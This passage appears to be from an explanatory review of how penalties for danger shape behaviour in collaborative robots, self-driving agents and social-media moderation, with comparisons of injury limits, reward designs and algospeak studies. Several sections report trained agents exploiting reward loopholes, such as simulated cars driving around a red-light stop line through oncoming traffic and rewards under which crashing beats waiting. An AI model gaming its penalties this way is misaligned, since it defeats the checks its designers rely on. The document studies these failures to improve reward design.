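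### What the industrial standards require

Zanella and colleagues report that Annex M of ISO 10218-2, last revised in 2025, adopts without change the limits for human-robot contact in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. The revision also no longer treats a robot as collaborative in itself, so engineers have to design and validate the whole application, including the tool in the gripper and the workplace layout.

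Where contact is possible, the limits cap the force and pressure on each part of the body. They rest largely on a study at the University of Mainz that measured when pressure becomes painful, in 100 healthy adults and 29 places on the body. For contacts shorter than half a second, the standard doubles these limits, except on the skull, forehead and face. An engineer can convert a force limit $F_{\max}$ into a speed limit with the spring model, where $k$ is the stiffness of the tissue:

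$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\,\mu}}.$$

For a brief blow to an unclamped chest, with a force limit of 280 N, this gives a maximum speed of 0.49 m/s for the 20 kg arm and 1.28 m/s for the 2 kg arm.

The standard offers both a simple signal and a model of harm. The model estimates how bad a collision would be but not how likely it is, so it covers only one of the two parts of risk.

Zanella and colleagues calculated the permitted speeds for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, without a tool. The speeds in the middle column below apply if the person can recoil and the controller knows the arm's effective mass in every posture. Those in the right-hand column apply if clamping is possible and the controller uses the standard's fixed estimate of the mass, which is the load plus half the mass of the moving parts.

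| Body part | Free to recoil, mass known | Possibly clamped, fixed mass |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.22 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Lower legs | 0.83 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| Chest | 1.55 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 2.21 m/s | 0.31 m/s |

A cap of 0.25 m/s is too fast for the face in both columns, but six times slower than necessary for a chest that can recoil. For some robot arms it happens to be about right. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applied the standard's formula to two larger collaborative robots striking a 5.3 kg measuring device and obtained limits of 0.26 and 0.32 m/s. Thumm and colleagues note that heavy robots can exceed the force limits even below the cap.

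The fixed mass estimate usually makes the Panda slower than it needs to be, but in postures where the true effective mass is higher than the estimate, the formula allows speeds that are too high.

### From drop tests to a speed limit

The motion supervisor in *On making robots understand safety* (2012) uses limits derived from observed injuries. Haddadin, Haddadin and colleagues (2013) describe the method more briefly in German in *Biomechanisch sichere Geschwindigkeitsregelung für die Mensch-Roboter Interaktion*. They object to blanket limits with no biomechanical basis, and name the 2006 version of ISO 10218 as an example.

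The researchers began with 276 drop tests on samples of pig abdomen. They used three shapes that resemble common grippers and workpieces, which were two spheres with radii of 5 mm and 12.5 mm and a wedge with a narrow edge. They dropped each shape with different masses and at different speeds, then examined the tissue by eye and under a microscope. They graded the damage with a surgical classification of the soft-tissue injuries that accompany fractures. The worst injury they would accept was a bruise that left the skin closed and would heal completely.

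Next they fitted a straight line for each shape, giving the highest acceptable speed for an effective mass $m$:

$$v_{\max}=c_1 m+c_2, \qquad c_1<0.$$

Haddadin and colleagues shifted each line downward until all the data points lay above it. The lines connect mass, speed and shape directly to the injuries, so they need no theory of how force or energy causes a bruise. The researchers preferred this approach because injury mechanisms are complicated and a physical model would need its own validation.

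The robot stores the lines in a database, together with a list of points on its tool and the shape of the tool at each point. During motion, the supervisor goes through the following steps for every point:

1. It finds the direction in which the surface faces at that point.
2. It calculates the arm's effective mass in that direction from the current joint angles.
3. It looks up the permitted speed for that mass and shape.
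4. If the planned speed in that direction is higher, it scales the motion down to the permitted speed.

The point that requires the lowest speed determines how fast the tool moves. Suppose the line for a small sphere were $v_{\max}=2.5-0.15m$, where $m$ is the effective mass in kilograms and the coefficients are invented, and the planner asked for 1.5 m/s. In a posture with an effective mass of 4 kg, the limit would be 1.9 m/s and the supervisor would change nothing. At 10 kg, the limit would be 1.0 m/s and the supervisor would slow the arm by a third.

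Haddadin and colleagues tried the supervisor on a DLR lightweight arm whose tool combined the three shapes. When the tool moved from side to side, the arm moved more slowly when the small sphere led. The arm was too light and slow to exceed the real limits with that tool, so the researchers had cut the limits to a fifth of their real values to make the effect visible. The test therefore shows that the supervisor slows the arm in the right situations, but could not show that it prevents injuries.

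In one result that shows how such a model can fail, the supervisor never slowed upward movements because the monitored points were all on the front and sides of the tool. A policy trained to finish quickly with the supervisor switched on could learn to use this gap.

### Sparse data and missing information

The injury data have gaps. Dead tissue has no muscle tension and cannot pull away, and it gives no information about pain, bleeding or nerve damage. Haddadin and colleagues argue that their tests are closer to a worst case than to a mild one. That is plausible for bruises on the abdomen, but the tests did not cover eyes, fingers or contact with the corners of the wedge. The standard's limits cover more of the body, but only for the onset of pain under slow pressure. Thumm and colleagues cite a study on tissue samples in which those limits were too high to prevent skin damage from sharp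 or edged objects during clamping.

A second difficulty is that the model needs people's positions as an input. Thumm and colleagues criticize the original approach for assuming that the person stands still and that the location and angle of contact are known in advance. Their own system, SARA shield, relaxes these assumptions by computing, in each control cycle, every position that the robot and the person could reach before the robot can brake to a stop. If the two regions do not overlap, the robot may move at full speed. Otherwise, the system checks whether the person could end up trapped between the robot and a surface, or between two parts of the robot, and applies the matching energy limit. When a planned movement fails the check, the robot follows the last braking path that passed.

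That adds a coarse estimate of how likely a collision is, the missing half of modeled risk, by treating each collision as either possible or impossible. It also requires the system to track the person continuously, with a known maximum error, and to have a map of anything that could trap someone. It assumes that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s and that nobody deliberately moves into a harmful contact.

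*Modularize-and-Conquer* (Hamad, Kurdas and colleagues, 2023), from the Technical University of Munich, extends the injury model to branching robots without a fixed base, such as an arm on a moving platform. The platform's motion contributes to the impact, so the software computes the dynamics of the whole body. MIRMI, the university's robotics institute, reports tests in simulation and in warehouses that the robots shared with workers.

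A fixed cap needs no tracking, no map and no injury database, and an inspector can check it with a single speed measurement. Zanella and colleagues observe that most industrial sites use fixed limits for this reason, and because current perception systems are not reliable enough. These are good reasons to use a fixed cap, but they don't justify setting it at 0.25 m/s. Without information about which body part it might hit or whether that part is free to recoil, the Panda has to stay at 0.10 m/s everywhere. For contact with an arm or torso that can recoil, it could safely move more than ten times as fast.

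### Training a policy under a force limit

The 2012 supervisor limits motion at run time and does not train a policy. It therefore does not show whether an agent penalized according to the injury curves would learn safer movements, such as approaching people in a posture with low effective mass, or exploit errors in the curves. It also does not show how a policy trained with a supervisor limiting its motion would behave without one.

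More recent work does put contact limits into training. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small arm in simulation to pick up an object from a person's open palm, where some contact with the hand is hard to avoid. The agent earned 500 points for reaching the object. The safety term was $50-F$, where $F$ is the contact force in newtons, and the final version doubled its weight. Smaller terms encouraged smooth movement and shorter steps near the hand.

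When the agent was trained only to reach the object, it pressed on the hand with more than 50 N in 52% of trials. Adding a force penalty reduced this to 13%, and the final combination of terms reduced it to 0.2%. Much of the second drop came from the terms for smoothness and step size, which concern the robot's movement rather than its effect on the hand. Without those terms, doubling the weight of the safety term made the robot too cautious.

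The final agent completed the task in about 87% of 1,000 simulated trials. Two constrained reinforcement learning methods with access to the same force readings completed 33% and 56%. This favors an ordinary penalty, though Mulkana and colleagues compared five sets of weights to find one that worked this well, and a safety budget is meant to spare designers that work. They did not train an agent with a penalty on speed alone, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement that simpler penalty would have achieved.

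The reward stays positive at forces well above the 50 N threshold. Leaving out the smaller terms, a contact of 10 N scores 500 + 2 × 40 = 580 points and a contact of 150 N scores 500 − 2 × 100 = 300. Gentle contact scores highest, but any contact below 300 N scores more than never reaching the hand. If the agent could not find a gentle approach, the penalty would therefore not teach it to stop reaching for the hand.

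Mulkana and colleagues then tested the policy on a real arm with 12 participants. In 360 handovers, the measured force stayed below 10 N. A run-time shield limited the arm's kinetic energy to 0.30 J during these tests. Since the shield assumes a constant mass of 0.93 kg, this is equivalent to a speed cap of 0.80 m/s. In the spring model, that cap alone would keep the force on a free 0.5 kg hand below 50 N only if the hand's stiffness were below about 12 N/mm, half the standard's value for the chest. The low forces are probably due more to the policy's gentle approach than to the cap. The policy was trained only on a simulated hand shaped like a flat plate, and it observes positions and velocity but not whether the hand is resting on a table.

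In *GentleHumanoid* (2025), a humanoid robot learns to hug people and handle fragile objects under a force limit between 5 and 15 N that changes every five seconds during training. The policy receives the current limit as an input, so an operator can later choose a softer or firmer touch without retraining. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) gives the simulated partner a solid body that pushes back. Its reward favors forces within a comfortable range and penalizes any force from parts of the robot that should not be touching the person, which a single limit on total force would miss.

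These force limits still depend on the contact surface. *GentleHumanoid* justifies its upper limit by assuming a contact area of at least 0.25 cm², where 15 N produces 60 N/cm², half the standard's pain limit for the chest. On an edge with an area of 0.05 cm², the same force would produce 300 N/cm², two and a half times the limit.

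## Self-driving agents: collision penalties compared with risk estimates

Researchers who train driving agents usually penalize the harm itself, the collision. They can do this because a simulator registers every collision and a car, unlike a robot arm that helps people, should never touch anyone. They don't need to find a warning sign to penalize, but the penalty comes only after a crash, so a car that misses a cyclist by a centimeter is penalized no more than one that leaves two meters. The penalty's effect also depends on its size relative to the rest of the reward.

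### What a crash costs in meters and minutes

Suppose a driving agent earns 1 point per meter and loses 100 points per crash. If it drives $D$ meters between crashes, it nets $D-100$ points per crash, while a parked agent earns 0. The agent breaks even at one crash every 100 meters, so one that crashes every 110 meters still scores better than a parked one.

The penalty discourages crashes that the agent can avoid without slowing down, but the reward for driving faster can exceed the added penalties for crashing more often. At 10 m/s with a crash every 1,000 meters, the agent earns 10 − 1 = 9 points per second. At 20 m/s with a crash every 250 meters, it earns 20 − 8 = 12 points per second, despite having eight times as many crashes per second.

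Waiting creates a different problem. Many rewards subtract a little at every step to discourage delay. If an obstacle permanently blocks the road and each step subtracts 0.1, waiting 1,000 steps lowers the score as much as a crash. At ten steps per second, that takes 100 seconds. If the agent would have to wait longer, it scores better by hitting the obstacle, because the crash ends the episode and the deductions stop.

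Discounting can hide this problem. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that waits forever loses only 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points in total, so it waits. With $\gamma=0.9995$, it would lose 200 points by waiting, so it scores higher by crashing. A designer who lengthens the planning horizon to improve the driving could therefore make crashing worthwhile without changing the collision penalty.

Some published rewards have much lower break-even points than this. *Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (2025) subtracts 0.05 from the reward per step and 1 per collision, so before discounting, 20 steps of waiting lower it as much as a crash. The simulator *SceneFactory* (2026) penalizes driving slower than 1 m/s to keep agents from learning to stop and wait.

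### Rewards in 19 driving papers

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They proposed eight sanity checks for reward functions. Four identify faults: rewards for driving habits that may conflict with the goal, ranking drives in the opposite order from people, too much tolerance for risk, and loopholes that agents have learned to exploit. The other four identify warning signs: a missing consideration, a consideration counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

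In 13 of the papers, the reward depended on how the agent drove as well as on what the driving achieved. The rewarded habits included keeping to the center of the lane, steering straight, overtaking, and not changing lanes. These habits usually accompany good driving, but a penalty on lane changes also discourages the agent from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

Knox and colleagues then compared two drives, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards for which they could calculate both scores. An extreme case is the reward in the original paper on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per meter and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, which is what the car earns by driving 0.02 millimeters. On a one-kilometer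 route, a completed drive earns 1,003 points, the drive that ends in a crash earns 501 and the parked car earns 0. The crashed car scores lower than the car that finishes almost entirely because it doesn't drive the second half-kilometer.

For the two remaining rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored worse than parking. One of these rewards came from a paper on crossing intersections with a blocked view. A successful crossing scores 0.8, parking until time runs out scores −1, and a crash halfway scores −10.1. Compared with parking, a success gains 1.8 points and a crash loses 9.1, so about five successes offset one crash. Each crossing is about 20 meters long, which puts the break-even point at 0.11 km per collision.

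The other reward, for driving through crowds, looks far stricter, though it still favors driving over staying parked if the car averages more than 1.02 km per collision. It subtracts $1000\,(v^2+0.5)$ for a crash at speed $v$, or about 2,300 points at the car's average speed. A parked car loses 120 points before time runs out, while a successful 40-meter drive loses 31. Each successful drive therefore saves 89 points, and about 25 of them offset one crash.

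This was the most cautious reward they could score, and it would still favor driving over parking even if the car crashed about 2,000 times as often as they estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers do in the United States. Their crash-rate estimate is rough, because it multiplies the rate of police-reported crashes by 37 to account for alcohol. Driving a kilometer through a crowd also gives a car more chances to hit something than driving an ordinary kilometer, though probably not 2,000 times as many.

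If a reward gives 1 point per meter, the crash penalty would need to be about 2 million points to bring the break-even point up to that drunk teenager's rate. With that penalty, an agent that still drives badly would learn not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They also suggest expressing the whole reward in money and cite the US Department of Transportation's 2020 figure of \$11.6 million for a statistical life. If a kilometer of travel were worth \$1, a fatal crash would then cancel the reward from 11.6 million kilometers.

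### Low break-even points and safe driving

A break-even point, meaning the worst driving that still earns more reward than parking, does not predict how often a trained agent will crash. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by having copies of the same policy drive among one another. Each car earned 0.25 points per waypoint and lost up to $1+0.1v$ points for a collision at $v$ m/s. At 10 m/s the largest penalty is 2 points, which a car could offset by reaching eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving. Yet Gigaflow, the earlier system on which they modeled their reward, averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometers between incidents. When careful driving slows an agent only slightly, even a small penalty makes careful driving the best option. An agent also loses all later rewards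 if a crash ends its drive.

Sisask and colleagues gave each car its own penalty weight, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Pairs in which both cars had weights below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. However, the weight made no difference to running off the road once it was above 0.25. Past some size, a larger penalty may add little, and the remaining failures may have other causes.

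Some of those causes lie in what the designers penalize. Knox and colleagues found only one learned loophole in the driving papers. In a racing game, the cars kept to the middle of the track because they were rewarded for it, even where a faster line existed. Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error had removed worse loopholes, since all eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the agent drove acceptably. Such tuning covers only the agents and situations that the designers tested. It may guarantee little about other agents, since the behavior of Pan and colleagues' traffic-control agents changed abruptly as their networks grew.

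The Tartu cars learned a more dangerous loophole. Their reward subtracted points for crossing a stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found that in 16% of them the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the others came from a difference in how the two simulators define a violation. The detour is a clear case of signal avoidance, since the car still runs the light and also faces oncoming traffic. They found the detour because CARLA counts violations separately from the training penalty, and they propose an additional penalty for driving through the intersection on red.

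Near misses also carried no penalty. In 64 test scenes with a pedestrian on a crosswalk, the car drove across in front of the pedestrian 15% of the time.

### Time-to-collision and headway

To penalize danger before a crash, designers often use one of two measures:

$$\text{time-to-collision}=\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}, \qquad \text{headway}=\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{own speed}}.$$

Time-to-collision is the time until a car hits the vehicle ahead if both keep their current speeds. Headway is the time the car needs to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) describe a typical penalty that is zero while time-to-collision stays above a threshold and may grow in proportion to 1/time-to-collision below it. They consider time-to-collision the better measure because a short headway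 is not always critical.

The invented cases below show what each measure misses. They assume that the reaction time is one second and that every vehicle brakes at 8 m/s².

| Situation | Time-to-collision | Headway | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s, 10 m behind a car at 30 m/s | None | 0.33 s | Crash if the car ahead brakes hard |
| 30 m/s, 60 m behind a car at 30 m/s | None | 2 s | Room to stop |
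| 30 m/s, 60 m from a stopped car | 2 s | 2 s | Crash at about 20 m/s |
| 2 m/s, 4 m from a stopped car | 2 s | 2 s | Stops with 1.75 m to spare |

A time-to-collision penalty doesn't apply to the tailgater in the first row, because the gap isn't closing. A headway penalty is the same for the second and third rows, although one is ordinary driving and the other is a crash that braking can no longer prevent. Neither measure separates the last two rows, because neither includes braking distance or impact severity.

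The effect of such a measure also depends on how the designer combines it with progress. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies the reward for progress by several factors between 0.1 and 1, one of which is time-to-collision. Dangerous progress therefore gets a smaller reward, but this factor alone can never make it score worse than standing still. The reward function also subtracts a separate penalty when time-to-collision is nearly critical, and gives −5 for a whole 3.2-second stretch of driving that contains a collision.

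Thresholds are also hard to set. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a reward that made the agent stop too early. Lower thresholds let the agent avoid the penalty and learn unsafe driving.

### A risk field around each vehicle

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, replaced these measures with a penalty that depends on the space a car needs to avoid a crash. They call it a risk field. If the gap between the agent's car and another vehicle is $g_x$ along the road and $g_y$ across it, the penalty is

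$$\text{penalty}=\frac{1}{\big(1+(g_x/r_x)^{p}+(g_y/r_y)^{q}\big)^{4}}.$$

The radii $r_x$ and $r_y$ set the elliptical clearance the agent should keep. The exponents $p$ and $q$ are 2 or 4, depending on whether the vehicles are following, meeting or crossing. The penalty is 1 at contact and falls quickly to almost zero beyond that clearance.

Abouelazm and colleagues calculate the field twice and give each result half the weight. The geometric part uses fixed radii of 2 meters along the road and 0.5 meters across it, whatever the vehicles are doing. The dynamic part calculates the radii from a worst case, using formulas adapted from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a framework for minimum safe distances. When the agent follows another car, the worst case is that the car ahead brakes as hard as possible while the agent accelerates for a reaction time $\rho$ and then brakes gently:

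$$r_x=v\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b_{\max}}.$$

Here $a$ is the agent's strongest acceleration, $b_{\min}$ its gentle braking and $b_{\max}$ the other car's hardest braking. With the paper's values ($\rho=0.3$ s, $a=6$, $b_{\min}=4$ and $b_{\max}=8$ m/s²), two cars need a gap of 4.7 meters when both are moving at 4 m/s and 7.4 meters when both are moving at 6 m/s.

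Suppose the actual gap is 3 meters and the cars are directly in line, so the sideways gap counts as zero. The dynamic penalty is about 0.53 at 4 m/s and 0.90 at 6 m/s, while the geometric penalty is below 0.001 at both speeds. A penalty on time-to-collision would be zero in both cases because the cars are moving at the same speed, so the dynamic penalty catches tailgating that a time-to-collision penalty would miss.

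For vehicles on crossing paths, the dynamic part uses time-to-collision, calculated in two dimensions and assuming that both vehicles accelerate toward each other. The penalty starts at 7 seconds and rises logarithmically to its maximum at 0.7 seconds. When several vehicles are nearby, only the most dangerous one counts toward the penalty.

This is closer to modeled risk than plain time-to-collision is, because it depends on whether the agent could still stop, but it does not include an estimate of how likely the worst case is. Only the separate crash penalty accounts for severity, ranging from 25 points at a standstill to 50 at the top speed of 6 m/s.

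The rest of the reward covers traffic rules, progress, driving style and comfort. Abouelazm and colleagues leave out a penalty for running out of time so that the agent can wait for traffic to pass. But the driving-style term still deducts 0.125 points per step when the car is stationary, because it is missing its desired speed. Before discounting, 200 steps of waiting therefore lose the agent as many points as a crash at very low speed, so the blocked-road problem is smaller but remains.

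### What changed at the intersections

Abouelazm and colleagues trained agents in CARLA at seven intersections without traffic lights and tested them at three others. The agents drove using camera images and laser scans. One version of the reward included only traffic rules and progress, another added driving style and comfort, and the complete version added the risk field. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles present, as a share of the maximum.

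| Density | Outcome | Rules and progress | With style and comfort | With risk field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Collision | 42.5% | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| 0.5 | Left the road | 23.2% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.5 | Success | 34.2% | 64.0% | 73.1% |
| 1.0 | Collision | 61.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| 1.0 | Left the road | 16.7% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | Success | 21.2% | 36.3% | 48.4% |

The risk field reduced collisions by 15.9 percentage points at the lower density and 23.9 at the higher one. The agents' average speed rose from 3.26 to 3.47 m/s at the lower density, so they didn't reduce collisions just by slowing down. At the higher density, their average speed fell slightly.

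More drives ended off the road, which offset part of the improvement. Their share rose from 0.2% to 7.3% at density 0.5 and from zero to 12.8% at density 1.0, so success rose by only 9.1 and 12.1 percentage points, respectively. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the increase in off-road drives in heavy traffic as a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and finishing the drive.

The design of the reward suggests another explanation. The risk field surrounds vehicles and obstacles but not the edge of the road. An agent that swerves away from another car reduces its risk penalty immediately, and it is penalized for leaving the road only when it leaves. Drifting toward the edge slightly lowers the reward through the driving-style term, which favors staying near the center of the lane. If this explanation is right, a risk penalty on the road edge should help. Abouelazm and colleagues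 did not test this, but *SceneFactory* has such a penalty, based on the time until the car would reach the edge.

They also did not train an agent with an ordinary time-to-collision penalty, so the experiment shows that adding the risk field is better than having no advance warning of danger, but not that its extra detail makes it better than the simpler penalty.

### Learning to predict risk

A risk field's formulas are fixed before training, but an agent can instead learn to predict the consequences of its actions. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the total future safety cost of an action. To calculate the cost, a program projects every vehicle's path, assuming that the other vehicles keep their speed and rate of turn. It enlarges each vehicle by 20% to 50% to allow for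 errors in the projection, and adds a cost wherever the projected vehicles overlap. The cost is larger if the agent is driving fast.

The critic guides training through a Lagrange multiplier and also corrects individual actions. If the estimated cost of an action exceeds a threshold, the program adjusts the action in up to 50 small steps until the estimate is acceptable, before the car carries it out.

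The complete system crashed in 1.6% of simulated intersection crossings, compared with 13.7% for an agent penalized for getting close to other vehicles. Crashes include leaving the road, so an agent could not lower its crash rate by driving off the road to avoid a collision. But the distance penalty was a weak baseline because it began only 0.5 meters from another vehicle. At the target speed of 9 m/s, a car travels 1.8 meters between decisions in training, so a car heading straight for another could cross the whole penalized zone before its next decision. The penalty barely improved on the 15.2% crash rate of the same algorithm without it.

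Much of the system's advantage also came from the attention mechanism Leng and colleagues added, which is unrelated to risk and helps the network pick out the vehicles that matter.

| Version | Mean crash rate |
|---|---|
| Neither addition | 15.2% |
| Safety critic with action correction | 7.6% |
| Attention | 4.3% |
| Both | 1.6% |

Attention alone did better than the safety critic alone, but adding the critic to attention removed more than half of the remaining crashes. A standard constrained method that does not correct actions had a crash rate of 12.6%. This suggests that much of the critic's benefit came from correcting actions. If so, the result is weaker evidence of how a risk penalty affects the policy itself.

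### Probability times harm

Unlike these penalties, the risk measure in *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) multiplies a probability by a severity, as the definition of modeled risk requires. For every nearby road user, the program predicts a path, estimates the probability of a collision, and multiplies it by an estimate of harm that rises with the change in speed each party would undergo. The highest value along the planned path becomes the risk for the car and that road user, and training keeps the resulting cost under a set limit.

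The risk estimate depends on whose harm is counted. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by about 0.5 m/s. Li and Okhrin compare a "selfish" cost function, which counts only the risk to the agent's own car, with an "ethical" one, which counts the risk to everyone. The selfish function gives hitting the pedestrian only a small penalty. The ethical function also penalizes unequal risks and, separately, the worst possible harm regardless of its probability. Whether to add these penalties is an ethical choice that can't be settled by predicting collisions more accurately.

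To save computing time, the program first checks whether the car would overlap the other road user's most likely position, and sets the collision probability to zero if it would not. A path that clears a pedestrian's predicted position by 10 centimeters is therefore treated as having no chance of a collision, however uncertain the prediction. The term for worst possible harm may still discourage such a path, but an agent that minimized only expected harm could learn to pass very close to pedestrians.

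### Parameters chosen by hand

*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026) uses a risk field that includes road edges, unlike the earlier field. The field adds up risks from obstacles, lane position, road boundaries and discomfort, and the reward subtracts the total at every step. The risk from a vehicle at distance $d$ is $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)\,(1+\lambda\,\Delta v)$, where $\Delta v$ is the relative speed and the designer chooses $\sigma$ and $\lambda$. The reward also subtracts lane deviation and jerkiness separately, so it counts both twice, which is one of Knox and colleagues' warning signs. Liu reports better training curves than standard methods, but gives no table of collision rates to compare with the other results.

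Liu writes that designers should calibrate such coefficients from traffic rules, vehicle limits and accident statistics. Without calibration, a risk value of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of a crash. To test an estimate, researchers could group many situations by estimated risk and check whether crashes are more frequent in the higher-risk groups. Abouelazm and colleagues and Leng and colleagues report how often their trained agents crashed. This is a different test, because an agent can crash less often with a badly calibrated penalty if the penalty happens to suit the simulated traffic.

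Suppose rain halves both cars' braking from the values used in the 2025 risk field. At 6 m/s, the worst-case gap rises from 7.4 to 12.8 meters, but a field with the original settings would give a 10-meter gap a dynamic penalty of only about 0.003. The agent would have almost no reason to drop back, although it could no longer be sure of stopping in time. Tests in the same dry simulator would not reveal the error.

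Simulated traffic may also make collisions unusually easy to avoid. In Leng and colleagues' tests, the other cars predict conflicts two seconds ahead and yield according to priority. Sisask and colleagues note that their training assumes perfect knowledge of every nearby object, while real sensors make errors and cannot see behind walls. A risk estimate that relies on sensors omits any pedestrian they fail to detect. Liu proposes repeatedly checking simulated results against records from real fleets, including near misses and the moments when human drivers took over.

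## Banned words on social media and how users responded

Unlike a driving simulator, which records every crash, a social media company cannot observe whether a post has led a reader to stop eating or to attack someone. It can scan the words in the post, so it penalizes certain words instead. Users then adapt much as trained agents do, though they can also talk to one another, guess at a rule before they are penalized, and leave the platform. Their best-known adaptation is to change a word's spelling or replace the word. Researchers call this algospeak when users do it to avoid automated moderation.

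### How platforms penalize words

The simplest filter compares each post with a list of banned words and acts on any match. A classifier learns from posts that people have labeled acceptable or unacceptable, then scores each new post and flags it if the score passes a threshold. It can take context into account, but it scores the post itself rather than the post's effect on readers.

*How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) describes creators who said TikTok had penalized them by removing their videos, temporarily blocking them from uploading, or banning their accounts. A platform can also leave a post up but reduce its reach, for instance by leaving it out of search results. Users call this shadowbanning when the platform does it without telling them. Reduced reach lowers the income of people who earn money from their posts, and EFF, a digital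 rights group, points out that creators go unpaid when a filter mistakenly makes their work hard to find.

Such mistakes can outnumber correct flags even when a filter is fairly accurate, because most posts are harmless. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts are harmful, a filter that catches 80% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones will flag 800 harmful posts and 1,980 harmless ones. About 71% of the flagged posts are therefore harmless.

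A user whose post is flagged can drop the subject or write the same thing with a different spelling, and either may stop the penalty. A post with an altered spelling could therefore be a harmful one that still reaches readers, a harmless one that has escaped a false alarm, or one that no filter would have flagged anyway.

### Eating-disorder tags on Instagram

In 2012, Instagram restricted tags used by pro-eating-disorder communities, whose members treat anorexia and bulimia as acceptable ways of living and give one another advice and support. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) explains that people could still post the banned tags, but the tags no longer appeared in search results. The penalty for using a banned tag was therefore a smaller audience. Instagram kept some other tags searchable and added a content warning and links to sources of help.

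*Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users largely stopped using the banned tags and switched to similar spellings, so anyone who counted only the banned tags would have concluded that the policy had worked. The 17 tags that Instagram had restricted had an average of 40 variants each, or about 680 in total, and one tag had 107.

In this case of signal avoidance, posts under the variant tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the wider eating-disorder community. They also received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts under the original tags.

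Georgia Tech goes further in its headline, claiming that banning words makes the problem worse. The researchers suggest one possible reason: a search that had once found only the intended word now turned up dozens of similar tags, so users had more to look at. But the difference in likes has other possible explanations. Posts under a banned tag had lost their search traffic, which would lower their likes anyway. The most committed members may also have been the quickest to adopt the variants, in which case the new tags brought together people who were already in distress. To show that the ban harmed members, researchers would have to compare them with a similar community that faced no ban.

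*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) analyzed more than two million posts from the community and found that after the ban, variant spellings became more frequent over time and moved further from the original words. Newcomers drove the change by adopting the most extreme spellings. Stewart and colleagues link this to how communities use language to build solidarity and set themselves apart from outsiders. If the spellings had become a sign of membership, users might have kept them even if Instagram had lifted the ban, whereas a cart that disguises its route to avoid a sensor has no such reason to continue once the sensor is gone.

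Similar content was still easy to find on another platform years later. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) shows a Twitter search in which one of the community's own terms returned posts promoting food restriction. A single search cannot show how common such posts were.

Georgia Tech suggests leaving the tags searchable and showing links to organizations that offer help when someone selects a tag, or offering recovery-related terms in the search box. Users could then use the ordinary spelling without losing their audience, so they would have less reason to change it, and the platform could still direct people searching for the tags to help. The study's results don't establish that these proposals would work better.

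### Harmless videos with alarming words

For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023), Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators from the United States, Britain and Canada about why they altered words. The creators had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers and made videos about subjects such as sex education, books, comedy and race. The researchers found them by searching TikTok for 70 known substitutions, so everyone they interviewed had used at least one.

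Most of the creators said that TikTok had penalized them for specific violations and that the videos were harmless. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said TikTok had removed a video for harassment because it contained the word "harassment". Another, who reviewed books, avoided the word "murder" even when the murder was fictional. A queer creator used an anti-gay slur in a reclaimed sense and said TikTok always removed it as hate speech. In each case, the creator believed the moderation system had flagged a word regardless of how the video used it.

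Altering a word's spelling helps these creators avoid mistaken removals, but it also hides the classifier's mistakes from the platform. When a creator appeals a mistaken removal, the company gets an example it can use to improve its classifier. Without that example, the next person who uses the ordinary spelling may run into the same mistake.

The correction may not last, either. Many of the creators thought TikTok's system gradually learned what the altered words meant and began to penalize those too. If a platform bans a new spelling without considering context, it again catches harmful and harmless posts together. Several creators resented the effort of avoiding the filter, and one complained of spending more time on that than on making useful videos.

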